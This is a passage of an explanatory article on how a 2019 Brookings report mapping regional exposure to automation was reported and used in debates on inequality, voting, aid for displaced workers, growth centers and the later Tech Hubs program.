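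Employment alone would be a poor test of the predictions. Frank and colleagues give the example of bank tellers, whose numbers rose after cash machines took over part of their work. Counting only jobs would have made a prediction that automation would affect tellers look wrong, even though their tasks had changed a great deal.

The differences between states are also small enough to be hard to detect. If employers everywhere had automated a tenth of the exposed tasks and cut jobs in proportion, Indiana would have lost 4.9 percent of its employment and New York State 4.2 percent. That gap of about 0.6 percentage points (before rounding) would be very hard to separate from the effects of the pandemic, migration and swings in the car industry, so a comparison of states would probably find nothing even if the map were right. Counties are a better place to look because the most and least exposed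 would differ by about 3.3 points under the same assumption, although the job data for the smallest counties rely most on estimates. Finding no effect by 2026 wouldn't settle whether the map is right, since McKinsey did not expect automation to reach its full technical potential until the 2040s.

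## How were the findings used in debates about regional inequality?

Journalists first used the findings as a forecast of job losses. On the day the report came out, Axios said in *Automation is set to hit the heartland the hardest — again* that a quarter of American jobs had a high chance of "being wiped out by automation". Muro, Maxim and Whiton had made a much weaker claim, that machines could technically do at least 70 percent of the tasks in those jobs. They wrote that their figures describe "what is possible—not what is likely". As VentureBeat reported, only 0.5 percent of workers have jobs in which machines could do everything.

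The Axios story ended with a World Economic Forum estimate that retraining 1.4 million displaced workers would cost about $34 billion. That number of workers fits poorly with the story's claim about a quarter of American jobs, which is 36 million, or about 26 times as many.

Muro, Maxim and Whiton are partly responsible for this reading. Their policy chapter describes a quarter of workers as "projected" to see 70 percent of their tasks disappear, which presents an upper bound as a forecast. Muro also predicted, in the Ohio Sentinel-Tribune's *Robots aren’t replacing everyone*, that restaurants would get by with "significantly reduced workforces". A reporter could reasonably conclude that job losses were the main point.

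CityLab (2019) was more careful, listing what the authors couldn't predict and explaining that they expected little effect on total employment. Muro also told CityLab that automation had become cheap enough to replace even low-paid workers. If so, low wages would protect poor places less than one might expect. But the article gives no figures, and output per worker in hotels and restaurants fell before 2016, which suggests that this replacement hadn't happened yet.

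Kelleher's (2019) *A.I. Could Widen Economic Disparity Between Urban and Rural Areas*, published in Fortune, presented the report as a warning that the gap between coastal cities and the Heartland would grow. That may turn out to be right, but exposure to automation doesn't by itself predict income. A factory town that automates could become richer or poorer, depending on who gets the gains and whether laid-off workers find other jobs.

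### How Louisville took the news

Local coverage in Louisville, Kentucky, was closer to the report's meaning. Louisville Public Media reported that the metro area's exposure was 47.9 percent, the eighth highest among the 100 largest metro areas. Ford, GE Appliances and UPS employ thousands of people there, some of whom already work beside sophisticated machines. Muro said machines wouldn't necessarily replace these workers outright, but might take over so many tasks that a factory needed fewer people for the rest.

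The station compared Louisville with 17 peer cities. Only Greensboro (48.5 percent) and Grand Rapids, Michigan (48.0 percent) were more exposed, and Columbus, Ohio, was the least exposed at 44.7 percent. Muro recommended training, certifications, hiring incentives and income support for low-paid workers. The advice is sensible, but Columbus could benefit from all of it too, so it is hard to see what Louisville should do differently because of its rank.

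Muro's forecast about timing may have been the more useful part of the message. He expected adoption to be "gradual, until it goes fast", with employers automating abruptly whenever the economy turned down. If he is right, a city that waits for layoffs before setting up training will act too late.

The report uses both "automation potential" and "automation risk", although Muro also said that it was about potential, not risk. One of its main findings begins "Automation risk varies across U.S. regions". The difference matters to someone on a Ford assembly line, because "risk" sounds like losing the job, while "potential" could mean a more productive one.

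### Exposure and the vote

Axios noticed that the five states with the largest shares of high-risk jobs all voted for Donald Trump in 2016, while the five with the smallest shares all voted for Hillary Clinton. Brookings' *Automation perpetuates the red-blue divide* extended the comparison to the congressional districts that voted in the 2018 midterm elections. Average exposure was 47.5 percent in Republican districts and 44.7 percent in Democratic ones. Democrats held 4 of the 50 most exposed districts and all 50 of the least exposed.

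The least exposed congressional districts included much of Silicon Valley, the Virginia suburbs of Washington and several parts of New York City. The most exposed included Georgia's 14th, which contains Dalton, and Indiana's 2nd, which contains Elkhart.

The contrast between the parties at the extremes, which Brookings called "much more dramatic" than the one between their averages, largely follows from the 2.8-point gap in those averages. Democrats had won 235 of the 435 seats. If each party's districts were spread around its average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of two percentage points (an assumption for illustration), Democrats would hold about 4 of the 50 most exposed districts and about 47 of the 50 least exposed.

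Brookings then linked exposure to voting by arguing that people in exposed jobs feel anxious about the future, and that this anxiety made them more receptive to Trump and the Republicans. But the analysis does not measure anxiety. It uses McKinsey's judgments of what machines could do, and a packer in Dalton may not know that the job scores 100 percent.

A district's average exposure also can't show whether the exposed workers in it were the ones voting Republican. The average automation potential of workers' jobs is 47 percent for Hispanic workers, 44 percent for Black workers and 40 percent for white workers. It is 49 percent for workers aged 16 to 24. Hispanic, Black and young voters mostly supported Democrats in 2018, so the most exposed groups were often not the most Republican. Many other things affect how these groups vote, but the same is true of districts.

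The economist Jed Kolko, whom Brookings quotes, made a related objection. He considers it nearly impossible to separate automation from other influences because "demographic characteristics and economic conditions are themselves related". Education is the clearest example. People without a degree have more automatable jobs, and graduates had been moving toward the Democrats for years. A district with few graduates would therefore tend to be both more exposed and more Republican, even if no one there had ever worried about automation.

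Comparing districts with similar levels of education would help only partly, because much of the remaining difference in exposure would come from manufacturing, and imports had hurt many of the same factory towns. Brookings reported averages and rankings but did not attempt such a comparison.

The district figures also show which party held each seat but don't measure whether votes had changed. Alabama's 4th district is among the most exposed, but it has elected Republicans to the House since 1996, long before the backlash that Brookings wanted to explain. Iowa's 2nd, which Brookings gives as an example of the backlash, voted for Trump in 2016 but re-elected a Democrat to Congress in 2018. A more informative test would be whether votes shifted most where employers had installed machines. Carl Benedikt Frey and colleagues, whom Brookings cites, came closer to this test in their study of industrial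 robots and the 2016 election. They concluded that automation had pushed voters toward radical change.

Brookings conceded that no single factor determines how a place votes, but still called automation a "subtle, real, and far-reaching factor". The report's own numbers don't establish that claim. They better support its other conclusion, that the parties have reason to cooperate because large numbers of production workers, drivers and clerks are at risk in both Democratic and Republican districts. Average exposure in Democratic districts was 94 percent of the Republican figure.

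### Help for displaced workers

Muro and colleagues wanted to help both displaced workers, wherever they live, and the places where many of them live. Their main proposal for workers was a Universal Adjustment Benefit, which would give the same support to everyone who loses a job through a closure or cutback, whatever caused it.

At the time, the help available to people who lost their jobs depended on the cause. The federal Trade Adjustment Assistance program helped those who lost jobs to foreign competition. More than half of its participants received training in 2015, and those in training could get 18 months of income support after their unemployment insurance ran out. People who lost their jobs to machines had to rely on the general workforce program, in which 12 percent of participants received training.

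The new benefit would have three parts:

- Career counseling, with automatic enrollment, so that people don't miss help they never knew to ask for.
- Retraining linked to local employers and actual vacancies.
- Income support for up to two years while a person is in training. All states would also have to offer at least six months of unemployment benefits, when some offered as little as 12 weeks.

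The evidence is strongest for counseling, which is cheap. Studies have consistently found that it raises earnings and shortens unemployment. Retraining is harder, especially for older workers who left school decades ago, and the authors admit that many people will see no point in it without a clear route to a decent job. Presidents Bill Clinton and Barack Obama had already proposed the basic idea of a single program for all displaced workers.

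A month after the report, Maxim and Muro (2019) argued for the benefit in *Automation and AI will disrupt the American labor force*. They expected the next phases of automation to be manageable for most workers, but pointed out that the highly exposed quarter still included some 36 million people who "could suffer displacement". They also noted that US spending on training and job matching had fallen by more than half since 1985 as a share of the economy. Employers were training fewer people too, and the latest round of the Census Bureau survey that used to track employer training no longer covered it.

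The benefit would work even if the map were wrong, an advantage the authors don't discuss. It would cover workers in New York's roughly 1.8 million high-risk jobs as well as those in Dalton's 29,000. It would also cover a software developer who lost a job to generative AI, although the 2019 scores made that job look very safe.

But helping workers can conflict with helping places. Muro and colleagues favored more support for people willing to move and cited a proposal for a tax credit of up to $15,000 for those who move more than 200 miles for work. Moving could be very good for a laid-off machinist in Kokomo, but the city would lose a worker and a customer.

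### Help for exposed places

For places that lose work to machines, Muro and colleagues wanted "community adjustment" similar to the Defense Department's aid to communities where it closes a base, which includes planning grants and help finding new uses for the site. They cite a government review which found that just over half of communities with closed bases had unemployment at or below the national rate. This is weak evidence that the aid worked, since many of them might have recovered without it. A base closure also has a date and leaves behind land and buildings, whereas automation may remove a few jobs at a time from dozens of employers.

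They also suggested subsidizing jobs directly in the hardest-hit areas. The subsidies would apply only to new hires, so that employers wouldn't collect money for jobs that already existed.

Their most ambitious idea was to turn about ten medium-sized metro areas into "growth poles". The federal government would choose them by competition and give each a large package of research funding, tax benefits and infrastructure. They argued that the usual small grants to many places had spread the money too thinly, and that a few strong centers could lift the regions around them.

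*The Case for Growth Centers*, published in December 2019, developed the idea in detail. Brookings produced it with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, and Muro and Whiton were among its authors. It proposed eight to ten centers at a cost of about $100 billion over ten years. Candidates would need more than 500,000 people, and selection would favor places with strong university research and an above-average share of graduates.

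These criteria work against the places that the automation maps showed as most exposed, because exposure is generally lower in large, well-educated metro areas. The proposal lists 35 possible centers, led by Madison, Wisconsin, and Minneapolis-St. Paul, where exposure is only 43.9 percent. The list omits Toledo, Las Vegas, Greensboro, Winston-Salem and Louisville, which were all among the eight most exposed of the 100 largest metro areas. Dalton, Kokomo and Elkhart are far too small to qualify. In February, Maxim and Muro had still written about "small-to-medium-sized metros".

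Brookings acknowledged that the plan was not meant for the most distressed communities, which would need other help, but it expected some benefits to reach them through commuting and supply chains. That is plausible for a town an hour from a growth center but much less so for one across the state.

### From growth centers to Tech Hubs

Congress created a smaller program of this kind in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. ITIF (2024) credits its 2019 growth-centers report with inspiring the legislation, and Brookings' *New tech hub investments aim to unleash diverse regional tech clusters* describes the Tech Hubs as "envisioned by Brookings Metro and others in 2019". Both organizations are describing their own influence, but the program clearly resembles the 2019 proposal.

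The automation report's connection to the law is more distant. Its passage on growth poles cites a 2018 Brookings paper on left-behind places by Clara Hendrickson, Muro and William Galston. The growth-centers proposal also lists that paper in its references, but not the automation report. The two 2019 publications share two authors and an earlier source, but this overlap is not evidence that the automation maps led to the Tech Hubs.

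The hubs also receive far less money than the 2019 proposal envisioned for its growth centers. Congress authorized $10 billion but appropriated much less. The federal Economic Development Administration (EDA) named 31 hubs in October 2023, and 12 of them had received money to carry out their plans before the latest round. According to EDA's *Regional Technology and Innovation Hubs (Tech Hubs)*, the agency announced on July 20, 2026 that it intended to award $169 million to six more, or about $28 million each for projects lasting up to five years. The 2019 proposal would have given each region an average of $687 million a year for research alone. ITIF's *Tech Hubs or Tech Dispersion?* (2025) concluded that the original vision had not been achieved, which seems fair given these sums.

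### Spared or left behind?

By 2025 the automation report had become an example of how quickly such estimates go out of date. In *AI and American Dynamism* (2025), Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, compared it with the generative AI map that Brookings had just published. He wrote that generative AI had "upended the assumptions" of the 2019 study.

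Orrell's account is broadly right, although it describes the 2019 forecast as an extension of automation trends between 1980 and 2016. The forecast relied instead on McKinsey's scores, which generative AI has made obsolete for much office work.

Orrell saw two ways to read the new map. In the hopeful reading, places that lost jobs to machines and imports will get some relief, because AI is now taking on the "brain work" of coastal cities and physical work is safer until robots can do it. In the gloomier reading, places with low exposure will miss out, because workers in cities full of AI users learn from one another, businesses go where the skilled people are, and ambitious young people leave rural areas to join them.

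Muro took both possibilities seriously but worried more about the second. In Route Fifty's *'Not your parents' automation'*, he said that big coastal cities could see both large benefits and a lot of disruption, but would probably have more money to help people through it. Smaller places might avoid the disruption but also miss the productivity gains, which he said "could very much exacerbate a regional divide".

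This worry is about the use of AI, which exposure doesn't measure. A town with few exposed jobs could still use AI well in those jobs. OpenAI's usage figures are therefore more relevant. Work Shift reported that ChatGPT use among college-aged adults was highest in California, Arizona, New York, New Jersey and Virginia, and that the Heartland lagged behind, except for Illinois. But these figures leave out older workers, and students' use of ChatGPT for essays may not make local businesses more productive.

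Commentators have treated both high and low exposure as bad for the same places. In 2019 they saw Toledo as at risk because machines could do much of its work, while in 2025 the concern was that it might lose out because chatbots could do little of that work. These views could both be true, since robots and chatbots do different things. But whether a place gains or loses also depends on whether local firms adopt the technology.

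In Milwaukee, where exposure to generative AI is about average, a group called the MKE Tech Hub Coalition helps midsize manufacturers adopt AI and train their staff before any layoffs. Muro and colleagues recommended a similar approach in 2019, calling for a national program to help firms in lagging regions adopt automation. The coalition's chief executive, Kathy Henrich, told Work Shift that Wisconsin's workforce is aging and shrinking, and that the state would struggle to grow without AI. Employers who can't find enough workers may benefit if a high share of their tasks can be automated.
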